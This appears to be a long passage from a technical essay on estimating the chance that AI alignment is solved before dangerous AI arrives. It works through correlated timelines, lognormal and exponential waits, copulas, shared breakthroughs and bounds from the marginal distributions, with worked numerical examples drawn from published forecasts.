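A shared cause may also speed up or slow down research in proportion, instead of shifting both dates by a number of years. In the simplest model of this, each event has a constant chance of happening per year, so the time until it happens is exponentially distributed. If alignment has a rate of 0.05 a year and dangerous AI a rate of 0.10, the average waits are 20 years and 10 years.

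In any short period before either event, alignment is half as likely to arrive as dangerous AI. So whenever the first of the two arrives, there is a one in three chance that it is alignment. *Stochastic Precedence and Minima Among Dependent Variables* (De Santis, Malinovsky and Spizzichino, 2019) states the general result that, for independent exponential waits, each event's chance of coming first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. For alignment, that is 0.05 ÷ 0.15.

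Now suppose all research is equally likely to move at double the expected speed or half of it. The rates for alignment and dangerous AI are then 0.10 and 0.20 in the fast case, and 0.025 and 0.05 in the slow case. Alignment comes first one third of the time in both cases, and so one third of the time overall. The two waits are no longer independent, because a long wait for one event suggests that research is slow, and their correlation is about 0.21.

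Adding an uncertain shared speed to the model also changes the distribution of each wait. The chance that dangerous AI takes more than 20 years rises from 14% to 19%, and the waits are no longer exponential. Keeping them exponential while making them dependent would require a copula. Unlike a shared delay, a shared speed can't bring the correlation close to 1. If the waits have finite variances, the correlation stays below one half however uncertain the speed is, because slower research also stretches the randomness specific to each event.

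This model comes from engineering. Lindley and Singpurwalla (1986), in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system*, objected to the usual assumption that the parts of a machine fail independently, since a harsh environment encourages all of them to fail early. Lai (1987), in a *Letter to the Editor*, pointed out a simpler way to write their model. Each part has the lifetime it would have had in the test environment, Y₁ or Y₂, and the real environment divides both by the same random number η:

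T₁ = Y₁ ÷ η and T₂ = Y₂ ÷ η

Lai rewrote the model to make its structure clearer, and the new form also makes the race easy to analyse. Dividing two lifetimes by the same positive number cannot change which is shorter, so η does not affect the order, just as S does not affect the gap.

De Santis and colleagues show that the one-third answer still holds if the two rates change over time, and even if the events are dependent, as long as the ratio between the rates stays the same until one event happens. If AI tools make both kinds of research ten times faster by 2030, alignment's chance of coming first does not change, but it does if the tools speed up one kind more than the other. If the uncertain speed affects only dangerous AI, for example, alignment comes first 20% of the time in the fast case and 50% in the slow case, or 35% overall.

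A shared speed changes the length of the gap between the two dates. Survival statisticians call an unobserved multiplier on a group's risks a *frailty*. Goethals, Janssen and Duchateau (2012) found in *Frailties and copulas, not two of a kind* that a frailty below 1 delays both events in a pair and moves them further apart. With exponential waits, halving the multiplier doubles both waits and the gap between them. If alignment would have taken six years and dangerous AI four, they now take twelve and eight, so alignment arrives four years too late instead of two.

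A shared research speed matters when part of the race doesn't depend on it. Suppose developers need five years to put an alignment method in place, however fast research is going. At the expected speed, there is a 61% chance that dangerous AI takes more than five years to arrive, and alignment then has its usual one-in-three chance, so the overall chance of being in time is 20%. It is 26% in the slow case and 12% in the fast case. A shared delay that adds the same number of years to both dates would not have this effect, because the five-year lag would reduce the chance of being in time by the same proportion as before.

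Goethals and colleagues also fitted several models to real malaria data from 150 villages, some of which had more mosquitoes than others. In each village, one child received a bednet and another did not. In the shared-frailty model, a child with a net had 0.76 times the risk, at any moment, of the child without one. This implies that the child with the net would catch malaria first in 43% of villages if the study ran long enough, however many mosquitoes a village had. A copula model, which specifies the marginals separately from the dependence, gave a ratio of 0.61. The two ratios measure slightly different things, because the frailty model compares children in the same village and the copula model compares all the children with nets to all those without. Researchers who treated the models as interchangeable would still have reported noticeably different benefits from the same nets.

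Because the shared speed drops out, we can study the order of two events without estimating the speed. Andersen, Gerster and Madsen (2011) did this in *Models for Survival in Matched Pairs*, using data on 16,310 Danish female twins to see whether education affects the risk of breast cancer. Among identical twins, an ordinary comparison put the risk for better-educated women at 1.43 times that of less-educated women. Comparing each woman only with her own twin, which removes the effect of whatever the pair has in common, gave a ratio of 0.82, with a range of uncertainty from 0.41 to 1.67. The apparent effect may therefore have come from the women's families. However, only 234 observations were informative in the comparison within pairs.

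We have no earlier AI races to compare in this way, but a forecaster can still directly estimate how fast alignment is moving relative to dangerous AI. This may be easier than estimating how fast either is moving on its own.

### Is the shared uncertainty already in the forecast?

Before choosing a correlation, a forecaster should check whether the stated marginals already include uncertainty about the shared cause, S. One way is to imagine learning the exact value of S. If that would narrow the forecaster's range for each date, the stated ranges already include this uncertainty, and the correlation attributes part of their existing width to S. If the ranges would stay just as wide, they leave out the uncertainty about S, and it has to be added.

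The answer depends on what a forecast assumes. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI milestones, announced that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. Its earlier materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Anyone who uses the new dates for C has to add the delay from a possible slowdown. If the slowdown would delay alignment by the same amount, adding that delay to both dates leaves the success probability unchanged.

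Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked when artificial general intelligence will arrive, with the only stated condition being that it arrives before 2100. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People who give such a wide range have probably already allowed for slowdowns. Adding another shared delay would count the same uncertainty twice, so a model of the correlation should treat the shared delay as part of the existing range.

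Many forecasts will include some shared causes and omit others. Suppose the five-year spread in the base example already includes a shared technical uncertainty with a three-year spread. The uncertainty specific to each date then has a four-year spread, and the success probability is 30%. Adding a slowdown with a 10-year spread, which the forecasts omitted, raises the correlation to 0.87 but leaves the probability at 30%. Using that correlation with the original five-year spreads would give about 12%.

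A worse mistake is to take the two dates from forecasts with different conditions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers in 2023 about two very similar milestones. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They also asked about automating every occupation, but without that instruction. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers were so far apart, and they mention the instruction as one of several possible reasons.

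The same mismatch could badly distort the estimated chance that alignment arrives first. Suppose a possible disruption would delay both dates by an average of four years, with a spread of three, but only the alignment forecast allows for it. Alignment's mean date moves to 2041 while dangerous AI's stays at 2034, and the success probability appears to be 18%. Including the disruption in both forecasts, or leaving it out of both, returns the probability to 34%.

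## What changes when the waiting times are skewed or may never end?

A normal distribution extends without limit in both directions, so some of its probability always lies in the past. As of December 2026, the base example implies an 8% chance that dangerous AI has already arrived and a 2% chance that a good enough alignment method has. The 8% makes sense only for someone who suspects that a dangerous system already exists unnoticed. The problem gets worse when the expected arrival date is nearer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much. A normal distribution centred one year ahead, with a standard deviation of five years, would put 42% of its probability in the past.

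A forecaster can fix this by conditioning on what has not happened yet. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates the probability of AGI by 2036 given that it had not arrived by 2020. In the base example with independent dates, the same fix raises the success probability only from 34% to 35%.

The missing right tail is a more serious problem. The base example gives dangerous AI about one chance in 1,500 of arriving after 2050. In *broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, which is close to the definition of C. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance that it takes less than three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred. Forecasters with shorter timelines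 also leave room for long delays. In the August 2026 forecasts of the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead's model gave AI a nearly 90% chance of fully automating coding by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut it to 80%.

Uncertainty about the pace of progress stretches the late side of a forecast more than the early side. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticises the AI Futures Project's model for depending too heavily on one parameter, which controls whether AI's progress towards longer tasks keeps accelerating. Changing that parameter could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Counted from early 2026, the wait would grow from about two years to about 23. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the skew also arises because growth in computing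 and human labour is slower further into the future, so the same amount of remaining progress takes more years.

### Waits that multiply

If research goes at half the expected speed, a 10-year wait becomes 20 years, and if it goes at twice the speed, the wait becomes five. Both errors are a factor of two, but the first adds 10 years and the second removes only five. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so doubling a wait adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm and halving it subtracts 0.69. When many independent factors multiply together, the logarithm of the wait is a sum of many terms and tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. A wait whose logarithm is normally distributed is called *lognormal*. It can never be negative, and its distribution has a long right tail.

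Ord noticed that three experts' 2023 forecasts for the automation of remote work had the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts. A lognormal model represents this easily. Stretching a forecast multiplies every wait by the same number, which shifts the bell curve of the waits' logarithms without changing its width.

A lognormal wait has a median and a *log spread*, which is the standard deviation of its logarithm. Suppose alignment has a median wait of 8 years from December 2026 and a log spread of 1.0, while dangerous AI has a median wait of 10 years and a log spread of 0.5. A log spread of 1.0 means a factor of 2.7 on either side of the median, so alignment has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 3 and 22 years. For dangerous AI, the factor is 1.65 and the corresponding range is 6 to 16 years.

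Alignment comes first when its wait is shorter, which means that the wait for dangerous AI divided by the wait for alignment is more than 1. The logarithm of that ratio is then positive. It equals the logarithm of one wait minus the logarithm of the other, so the formula for the variance of the gap applies to it, with log spreads in place of spreads. Writing σ₁ for the log spread of alignment's wait, σ₂ for that of dangerous AI's, and rho for the correlation between the two logarithms,

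variance of the log ratio = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × rho × σ₁ × σ₂

The mean of a normally distributed logarithm is also its median, and it equals the logarithm of the median wait. The mean of the log ratio is therefore ln(median wait for C ÷ median wait for A). If the two logarithms are jointly normal,

success probability = Phi(ln(ratio of medians) ÷ spread of the log ratio)

In the example, the ratio of medians is 10 ÷ 8, whose logarithm is 0.223. With independent waits, the spread of the log ratio is √1.25, or 1.12, so the success probability is Phi(0.20), or 58%.

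| Correlation of the logarithms | Spread of the log ratio | Success |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.50 | 56% |
| 0 | 1.12 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 67% |

At a correlation of 1, both waits are always the same number of log spreads from their medians, in the same direction. Alignment's wait has the larger log spread, so it grows faster than the wait for dangerous AI, and the two are equal at 12.5 years. Alignment comes first in the 67% of cases where both waits are shorter than 12.5 years, and dangerous AI comes first in the rest.

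The table keeps both log spreads fixed. An uncertain research speed shared by both waits would widen both spreads but, as before, would not change which wait is shorter. Adding a shared speed with a log spread of 1.0 to the independent version of the example raises the correlation of the logarithms from 0 to 0.63 and leaves the success probability at 58%.

Skewed waiting times do not always change the probability that alignment arrives first by much. If the base example uses lognormal waits, with medians of 10 years for alignment and 7 for dangerous AI and a log spread of 0.6 for both, that probability is still 34% at a correlation of zero and 17% at 0.8. But the chance that dangerous AI arrives after 2050 rises from 0.07% to more than 2%. The results differ more from the normal model's when one wait is much more uncertain than the other.

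### Medians decide, and means can mislead

The mean of a lognormal wait is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the log spread. In the worked example, the mean wait is 13.2 years for alignment and 11.3 years for dangerous AI, even though alignment's median wait is two years shorter.

With these means and the matching spreads in years, the normal formula gives a 46% probability that alignment arrives first if the dates are independent, and about 45% if the correlation in the logarithms is 0.8. The lognormal model gives 58% and 63%, so a forecaster who used the normal formula would get both the probability and the direction of correlation's effect wrong. In both models, a higher correlation helps the side that is ahead and cannot move the probability across 50%, but in the lognormal model the side that is ahead is the one with the earlier median.

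The mean wait for alignment is misleading because it depends on how late alignment arrives, even when dangerous AI has already arrived and the extra delay no longer affects success. In the example, one tenth of alignment's waits are longer than 29 years. Doubling all of those would raise the mean by five years, to 18.3 years. If the two dates are independent, it would lower the success probability by less than 0.2 percentage points, because dangerous AI has almost always arrived within 29 years.

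The medians and the means can fall in different orders only if the log spreads differ. When alignment has the earlier median, its mean is later if ln(ratio of medians) is less than half of σ₁² − σ₂². Here the log ratio is 0.223 and half the difference is 0.375, so alignment has the later mean.

The error can also make things look better than they are, and this version is more worrying given current forecasts. The log spread of 0.5 for dangerous AI is narrow compared with the spread of about 1.5 implied by Halstead's 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Suppose dangerous AI has a median wait of 10 years and a log spread of 1.5, while alignment has a median of 12 years and a log spread of 1.0. Alignment then comes first only 46% of the time if the waits are independent, and 42% if the correlation of their logarithms is 0.8, even though its mean wait is 20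 years and the mean for dangerous AI is 31.

A third kind of average is the mode, or most likely year, which usually comes before the median in a skewed forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that several newspapers compared the most likely year in an old forecast, 2027, with newer medians. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for AGI from 2028 to December 2030, a real delay but a shorter one than a comparison starting from 2027 suggests. Anyone combining published forecasts for A and C needs to check that both use the same kind of average, since a mode for one date and a median for the other would bias the estimated lead by years.

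### Is a lognormal skewed enough?

In the LessWrong forum discussion *What's a good probability distribution to use for AGI*, one participant called the lognormal "a good first guess" but thought its tails too small at both ends. Real forecasts support this for the late end. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. Ord's median wait of 12 years is four times his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is more than eight times his median. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports a forecast by Eli Lifland for automated coding that follows the same pattern: a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. A lognormal that matched the first two dates would put the 90th percentile in about 2054. Lifland now expects faster progress, so these dates are old, but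 they still show how he thought about the tail.

This weakens the rule about medians a little. Suppose dangerous AI has Ord's three percentiles, with a separate log spread for each half of the distribution, and alignment has the same median of 12 years and a log spread of 1.0. If the waits are independent, alignment comes first 53% of the time, whereas equal medians give 50% in the lognormal model. The extra three percentage points come from the long upper half of the distribution for dangerous AI.

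Other families have still heavier tails. *Predicting AGI*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen argue for using a Pareto distribution to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much progress remains before AGI, rather than when AGI itself will arrive. They concluded that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies much more than a normal distribution with the same median, because it places more of its early probability close to the present. A Pareto distribution can also have a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. Comparing mean dates then gives no answer, but the medians are still finite.

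Another participant in the LessWrong discussion expected a shorter right tail, arguing that the probability of AGI grows exponentially and suggesting 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. If the risk in each year grows at a known exponential rate, the cumulative probability rises quickly from 50% to near certainty. But nobody knows the rate, and averaging over many possible rates, some of them slow, makes the right tail longer. A forecaster would need strong evidence about the rate to leave only 1% for everything after 2040.

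### Two correlations for the same pair of dates

In the lognormal model, rho is the correlation between the logarithms of the two waiting times, so it measures how closely percentage changes in one wait go with percentage changes in the other. A forecaster who thinks in calendar dates will probably have in mind the correlation between the waits in years. That is a different number, and the success formula uses the correlation between the logarithms.

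To convert one into the other, begin with the product of the two waits. It is lognormal too, because its logarithm is the sum of two jointly normal logarithms. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) builds its dependent variables in the same way, by exponentiating a jointly normal pair. The median of the product is the product of the medians, and the variance of its logarithm is σ₁² + σ₂² + 2 × rho × σ₁ × σ₂. Applying the rule for the mean of a lognormal gives

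mean of the product = mean of A's wait × mean of C's wait × exp(rho × σ₁ × σ₂)

The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means, so it equals the two means multiplied together and then by exp(rho × σ₁ × σ₂) − 1. The variance of one wait is its covariance with itself, which is its squared mean times exp(σ²) − 1. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations in years cancels the means:

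correlation in years = (exp(rho × σ₁ × σ₂) − 1) ÷ √((exp(σ₁²) − 1) × (exp(σ₂²) − 1))

When the log spreads are small, the correlation between the logs of the waiting times is almost equal to the correlation between the times in years. In the worked example, with log spreads of 1.0 and 0.5, a log correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 0.70 in years. Log correlations of 1 and −1 correspond to 0.93 and −0.56, and no lognormal waiting times with these log spreads can have a correlation in years outside that range.

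Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), describe ordinary correlation as a natural measure of dependence for risks with normal or closely related distributions, and argue that risk managers need to understand dependence beyond correlation. Correlation can be a very poor measure for lognormal waiting times, which fall outside that family. Setting rho to 1 and −1 in the conversion formula gives the full range of correlations that two such waiting times can have.

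| Log spreads of the two waits | Lowest correlation in years | Highest correlation in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | −0.56 | 0.93 |
| 1 and 1 | −0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.09 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.0003 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, the log correlation is 1, so each wait determines the other exactly. The second wait is proportional to the fourth power of the first, so if the first doubles, the second becomes 16 times as long. But the correlation in years is close to zero, because it measures how well a straight line fits, and a few enormous waits dominate the calculation. A log spread of 4 is extreme, since it means a factor of 55 either way, while a log spread of 2 is not far above the roughly 1.7 implied by the upper halves of Ord's and Lifland's forecasts.

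A low correlation in years is therefore poor evidence that two skewed dates are nearly independent. If the log spreads are 2 for alignment and 1 for dangerous AI, a correlation of 0.6 in years means a log correlation of about 0.96. With medians still at 8 years for alignment and 10 for dangerous AI, using 0.6 in the success formula gives 56%, while the correct log correlation gives 58%. The error is small because the medians are close. If the median for dangerous AI were 20 years, the formula would give 72% instead of the correct 80%. Rank correlations don't need this conversion, because taking logarithms of the waits doesn't change their order.

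### If alignment is never solved

Even the longest tail assumes that alignment arrives eventually. Let q be the chance that it never does, perhaps because no method can work or because people stop looking. If this is independent of the date of dangerous AI,

success probability = (1 − q) × success probability if alignment is eventually solved

If q, the chance that alignment never arrives, is 20%, the probability that alignment comes first in the worked example falls from 58% to 46% for independent waits, from 63% to 50% at a log correlation of 0.8, and from 67% to 54% at a correlation of 1. Rho applies only to the cases in which both events happen. No value of rho can raise the probability above 80%, because alignment never arrives in the other 20% of cases.

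Changing the correlation can now move the probability from one side of 50% to the other, which is impossible in the plain normal and lognormal models. Correlation affects only the cases where a solution eventually comes. In those cases alignment's median wait is 8 years, compared with 10 for dangerous AI, so a higher correlation helps. Comparing the overall medians would suggest the opposite, because alignment's median wait is 11 years when the 20% of cases with no solution are included.

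The chance of never solving alignment may depend on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the 20% of cases in which alignment is never solved were exactly those in which dangerous AI comes earliest, within about six and a half years, and the waits were otherwise independent. The success probability would be 51% instead of 46%, because alignment would have come too late in most of those cases anyway. If they were the 20% in which dangerous AI comes latest, it would be 42%, because alignment would otherwise have come in time in most of them. The success probability cannot exceed 80% under any of these assumptions.

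Alignment that never arrives and alignment that arrives much too late have nearly the same effect on this calculation. In the example, dangerous AI has less than one chance in a thousand of taking more than 50 years, so someone who expects alignment to take two centuries should give nearly the same probability of success as someone who thinks it impossible. A forecast based only on people who named an alignment date can leave out both views.

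### If dangerous AI never comes

Dangerous AI may never arrive either. Governments could ban it permanently, a disaster could end advanced research, or the technology could prove harmless. If an alignment method appears in such a case, alignment has come first, though it wasn't needed to prevent a catastrophe. If neither ever appears, neither has come first, but misaligned AI still causes no catastrophe.

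Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI never comes and a 20% chance that alignment is never solved, and that the waiting times are independent if both happen. The probability that alignment comes first then depends on how likely it is that neither happens and on which outcomes the forecaster counts.

| What the forecaster counts | The two "nevers" are independent | Dangerous AI never comes only in cases where alignment never does |
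|---|---|---|
| Alignment arrives, and before any dangerous AI | 50% | 46% |
| The same, plus cases where neither ever arrives | 52% | 56% |
| Alignment first, among cases where dangerous AI arrives | 46% | 51% |

The right-hand column might describe a collapse or a ban that ends both kinds of research. Linking the two lowers the chance that alignment strictly comes first but raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, because some failures to solve alignment now occur in cases where nobody needed a solution. The middle row is relevant for estimating the overall risk. The bottom row is more useful for deciding how to prepare for dangerous AI, and it also fits forecasts that assume arrival, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Using that survey for C and reporting the result as an overall probability of safety would leave out every case in which the dangerous system never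 arrives, or arrives after the survey's cutoff of 2100.

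## What if one correlation number does not describe the dependence?

The two marginals and rho determine the whole joint distribution in the normal and lognormal models, but not in general. For example, the two dates might tend to be early together but late for separate reasons, or they might nearly coincide in most cases and lie a decade apart in the rest. Joint distributions with the same marginals and correlation can therefore give very different success probabilities.

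### From dates to percentiles

We can study dependence alone by replacing each date with its percentile in its own distribution. In the base example, 2032 is the 16th percentile for alignment, because it is one spread before the mean, and 2029 is the 16th percentile for dangerous AI. The percentiles of any continuous distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a tenth of the probability in each tenth of that range. The conversion therefore removes everything specific to the marginals and keeps only how the two percentiles are related.

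Statisticians call the joint distribution of the two percentiles a *copula*, because, as Durante, Quesada-Molina and Sempi (2006), in *A generalization of the Archimedean class of bivariate copulas*, explain, it "couples" a joint distribution to its marginals. Write K(u, v) for the probability that alignment falls at or below percentile u and dangerous AI at or below percentile v, with percentiles written as fractions. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that every joint distribution has a copula for which

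probability that A is by year x and C is by year y = K(F(x), G(y))

Here F(x) is the probability that alignment arrives by year x, and G(y) is the probability that dangerous AI arrives by year y. If both marginals are continuous, only one copula fits the joint distribution. Conversely, combining any marginals through a copula produces a valid joint distribution (Montes, Miranda and colleagues, 2015, *Sklar's theorem in an imprecise setting*). A forecaster can therefore choose the two marginals first and the dependence afterwards.

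In the base example, alignment has a 16% chance of arriving by 2032 and dangerous AI has a 34% chance. If the dates are independent, K(u, v) is u × v, and the chance that both arrive by then is about 5%. No copula can raise that chance above 16%, because it cannot exceed the chance that alignment arrives by then. It could be zero, since 16% and 34% add up to less than 100%. In general, K(u, v) is at most the smaller of u and v, and at least the larger of u + v − 1 and zero. These limits are called the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds.

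Changing the time scale does not change the copula. In *Relations between stochastic orderings and generalized stochastic precedence*, De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2013) point out that applying the same increasing function to both quantities changes neither the copula nor which quantity is smaller. The logarithm is one such function, so the normal and lognormal models share the Gaussian copula and differ only in their marginals.

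### Clusters of early dates and late dates

Copulas need a measure of dependence that uses only the order of dates. *Kendall's tau* compares two possible futures drawn independently from the same joint distribution. The pair agrees if the future with the earlier alignment date also has the earlier date for dangerous AI, and disagrees otherwise. Tau is the probability of agreement minus the probability of disagreement, so a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs agree. For the Gaussian copula, tau is (2/π) × arcsin(rho), so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of 0.59.

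For the same tau, the dependence can be stronger among early dates, as in the Clayton copula, or among late dates, as in the Gumbel copula. The next table compares the three copulas at a tau of 0.5. Its middle columns show the probability that alignment arrives in the earliest 5% of its distribution when dangerous AI arrives in the earliest 5% of its own, and the same probability for the latest 5%. If the dates were independent, both columns would show 5%.

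| Copula, with tau at 0.5 | Alignment very early, if dangerous AI is | Alignment very late, if dangerous AI is | Success in the base example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 40% | 40% | 22% |
| Clayton | 71% | 14% | 19% |
| Gumbel | 29% | 60% | 20% |

Mohtashami-Borzadaran and colleagues define *tail dependence* as the limit of these percentages as the 5% shrinks towards zero. Unless rho is exactly 1, the limit for the Gaussian copula is zero at both ends, so very early or very late values of the two dates are almost unconnected. The Clayton figure for early dates stays at about 71%, and the Gumbel figure for late dates settles at 59%.

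The choice of copula depends on what one expects to cause very early or very late dates. Someone might choose the Clayton copula if they think that only a general acceleration, such as AI systems taking over most research, could make either date very early, but that long delays would have separate causes. The Gumbel copula suits someone who expects early dates to come from unrelated breakthroughs and late ones from a shared disaster, such as a war that destroys most of the world's chip factories.

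This choice moves the success probability in the base example by only about two percentage points (last column). Reversing the Clayton copula, so that the late dates cluster, gives the same 19%, because the bell curves are symmetrical and have equal spreads. A forecaster with roughly normal marginals should spend more effort estimating how strong the dependence is than where in the distributions it is concentrated.

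### A closed form for exponential waits

The shape of the dependence matters more when the waits are skewed. Suppose alignment has a constant rate a of 0.05 a year and dangerous AI a constant rate c of 0.10, as in the earlier race at a shared speed. In that model, alignment's chance of arriving first stayed at one third because the uncertain speed widened both marginal distributions. Here both waits stay exponential as the dependence grows.

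The chance that alignment takes longer than s years is exp(−a × s), and the chance that dangerous AI takes longer than t years is exp(−c × t). A *survival copula* joins these chances of a longer wait in place of the percentiles themselves. With the Gumbel formula and a parameter θ of at least 1, the probability that alignment takes longer than s and dangerous AI longer than t is

S(s, t) = exp(−[(a × s)^θ + (c × t)^θ]^(1/θ))

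Setting θ to 1 gives independence, and tau is 1 − 1/θ. Because the formula now applies to survival probabilities, early arrivals cluster together instead of late ones.

Alignment comes first if it arrives at some time t while dangerous AI is still to come. The probability density of that event is the rate at which S falls as s increases, evaluated at s = t. To simplify it, let L stand for (a^θ + c^θ)^(1/θ). When s = t, the quantity in square brackets is (L × t)^θ, so S is exp(−L × t), and differentiating gives

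density of alignment arriving first at t = a^θ × L^(1−θ) × exp(−L × t)

Adding this up over all t replaces the exponential with 1/L and leaves a^θ ÷ L^θ. Therefore

success probability = a^θ ÷ (a^θ + c^θ)

Dependence raises the odds to the power θ. The odds that alignment arrives first are 1 to 2 when the waits are independent, 1 to 4 when θ is 2, and 1 to 32 when θ is 5. If the two rates were swapped, alignment's chance of arriving first would rise from 67% to 80% and then 97%. With equal rates, the chance is 50% at every θ. Throughout this family, as in the normal model, correlation favours whichever is already more likely to arrive first.

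The table adds the Clayton survival copula, under which late arrivals cluster.

| Tau | Success, early arrivals cluster (Gumbel) | Success, late arrivals cluster (Clayton) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 8% |

The two copulas agree at a tau of 0.5 but differ at 0.8. In the Clayton version, the shortest waits are almost independent, so if the first arrival comes right at the start, alignment still has its one-in-three chance of coming first. By the fifth year, that chance has dropped to 6%. In the Gumbel version, it is 3% whenever the first arrival comes. A forecaster who assumes exponential waits and a tau of 0.8 would have to decide which kind of clustering is more plausible before reporting a probability.

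Dependence also affects how long people wait until either alignment or dangerous AI arrives. Under the Gumbel model, this wait is exponential with rate L. *Errors Due to Departure from Independence in Exponential Series System* (2019) contains the same result for machines that stop when the first of two parts fails. The average wait is 6.7 years for independent dates and 8.9 years at a tau of 0.5.

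### When both dates fall at the same percentile

Under perfect positive dependence, the two dates always fall at the same percentile of their distributions, so if alignment arrives at its 30th percentile, dangerous AI does too. The success probability is then the share of percentiles at which alignment is earlier. The normal model gave 0% and 100% at a correlation of 1 because alignment was three years later at every percentile in the base example and three years earlier in its mirror image. Distributions of any shape give the same certainty if one date is earlier at every percentile.

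When the two distributions cross, alignment's chance of arriving first under perfect positive dependence is between 0% and 100%. In one example, dangerous AI follows Toby Ord's percentiles, and alignment has the same 12-year median and a log spread of 1.0. Dangerous AI comes first at each percentile below the median because Ord's distribution is slightly wider on the early side, but alignment comes first at each percentile above it because Ord's late tail is much longer. Perfect positive dependence therefore gives alignment exactly a 50% chance of arriving first, compared with 53% if the waits are independent.

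This calculation is easy with published forecasts, which often list only a few percentiles. If the alignment date is later than the dangerous AI date at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles but earlier at the 75th and 90th, and the curves cross only once, the success probability under perfect dependence is between 25% and 50%.

*Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018) traces this percentile-by-percentile comparison to 1876, when Charles Darwin asked Francis Galton about two sets of 15 measurements. Galton sorted each set, compared the values of equal rank, and found the expected order reversed only twice. He took this as strong evidence of a real difference. Chung and Feller later proved that if there is no difference, every number of reversals from 0 to 15 is equally likely, so two or fewer would happen by chance 3 times in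 16. Comparisons at neighbouring ranks tend to agree, as do comparisons at neighbouring percentiles of a forecast, so alignment being earlier at four of five listed percentiles is much weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be.

### A breakthrough that delivers both

In the models so far, the two dates almost never coincide. But a single discovery could deliver both alignment and dangerous AI at once. For example, a theory of how neural networks learn could show researchers both how to build a dangerous system and how to control it. The *Marshall-Olkin* model allows for this with three independent events, each occurring at a constant rate. The first delivers only alignment, the second only dangerous AI, and the third both. Alignment arrives at the earlier of the first and third events, and dangerous AI at the earlier of the second and third.

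Suppose the rates are 0.02 a year for alignment alone, 0.07 for dangerous AI alone, and 0.03 for the shared breakthrough. Alignment then has a total rate of 0.05 and dangerous AI a total rate of 0.10, the same marginals as before. The three rates add up to 0.12, and each event's chance of happening first is its rate divided by 0.12.

| What happens first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Alignment alone | 17% |
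| Dangerous AI alone | 58% |
| Both together | 25% |

The success probability is 17% if ties count as failures and 42% if they count as successes. It is 33% for independent dates, so the rule for ties determines whether the shared breakthrough raises or lowers that probability. Tau in this model is 0.25. A Gumbel survival copula with the same tau and marginals gives ties zero probability, and its success probability is 28%.

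A stronger link makes the rule for ties matter even more. If alignment can come only through the shared breakthrough, at a rate of 0.05, it never arrives strictly first. Dangerous AI arrives first half of the time, and the two arrive together the other half.

Whether a tie counts as a success should depend on what happens next. It is a failure if developers need even a month to put the alignment method in place, while anyone can build the dangerous system at once. If the method is ready to use on the day it is discovered and the dangerous system still needs a year of training, the tie is a success. The definition used so far, A before C, counts ties as failures.

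Ties also arise when forecasters record dates as whole years. In the base example, both dates fall in the same calendar year about 5% of the time if they are independent and about 8% at a correlation of 0.8. Anyone who simulates the race with whole years will misstate the success probability by several percentage points unless they split the ties or draw exact dates.

A shared event can help one side and delay the other, for instance if the two compete for the same researchers. Mohtashami-Borzadaran and colleagues built a version of the model in which the shared shock tends to come late for one component when it comes early for the other. With the rates above, their formula gives alignment a 36% chance of coming first, slightly more than under independence, and exact ties have zero probability.

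### What the marginals alone allow

A forecaster who does not know which copula to choose can still use the marginals to bound the success probability. The derivation takes a few lines.

Pick any year t. Alignment certainly fails to come first if dangerous AI has arrived by t and alignment has not. The chance of that is at least G(t) − F(t), because at most F(t) of the cases in which dangerous AI has arrived can also be cases in which alignment has. This holds for every year, so the year with the largest difference gives the tightest limit:

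success probability ≤ 1 − largest value of G(t) − F(t)

Swapping the roles of the two dates gives the lower limit. Alignment certainly comes first if it has arrived by t and dangerous AI has not, so

success probability ≥ largest value of F(t) − G(t), or zero if that is negative

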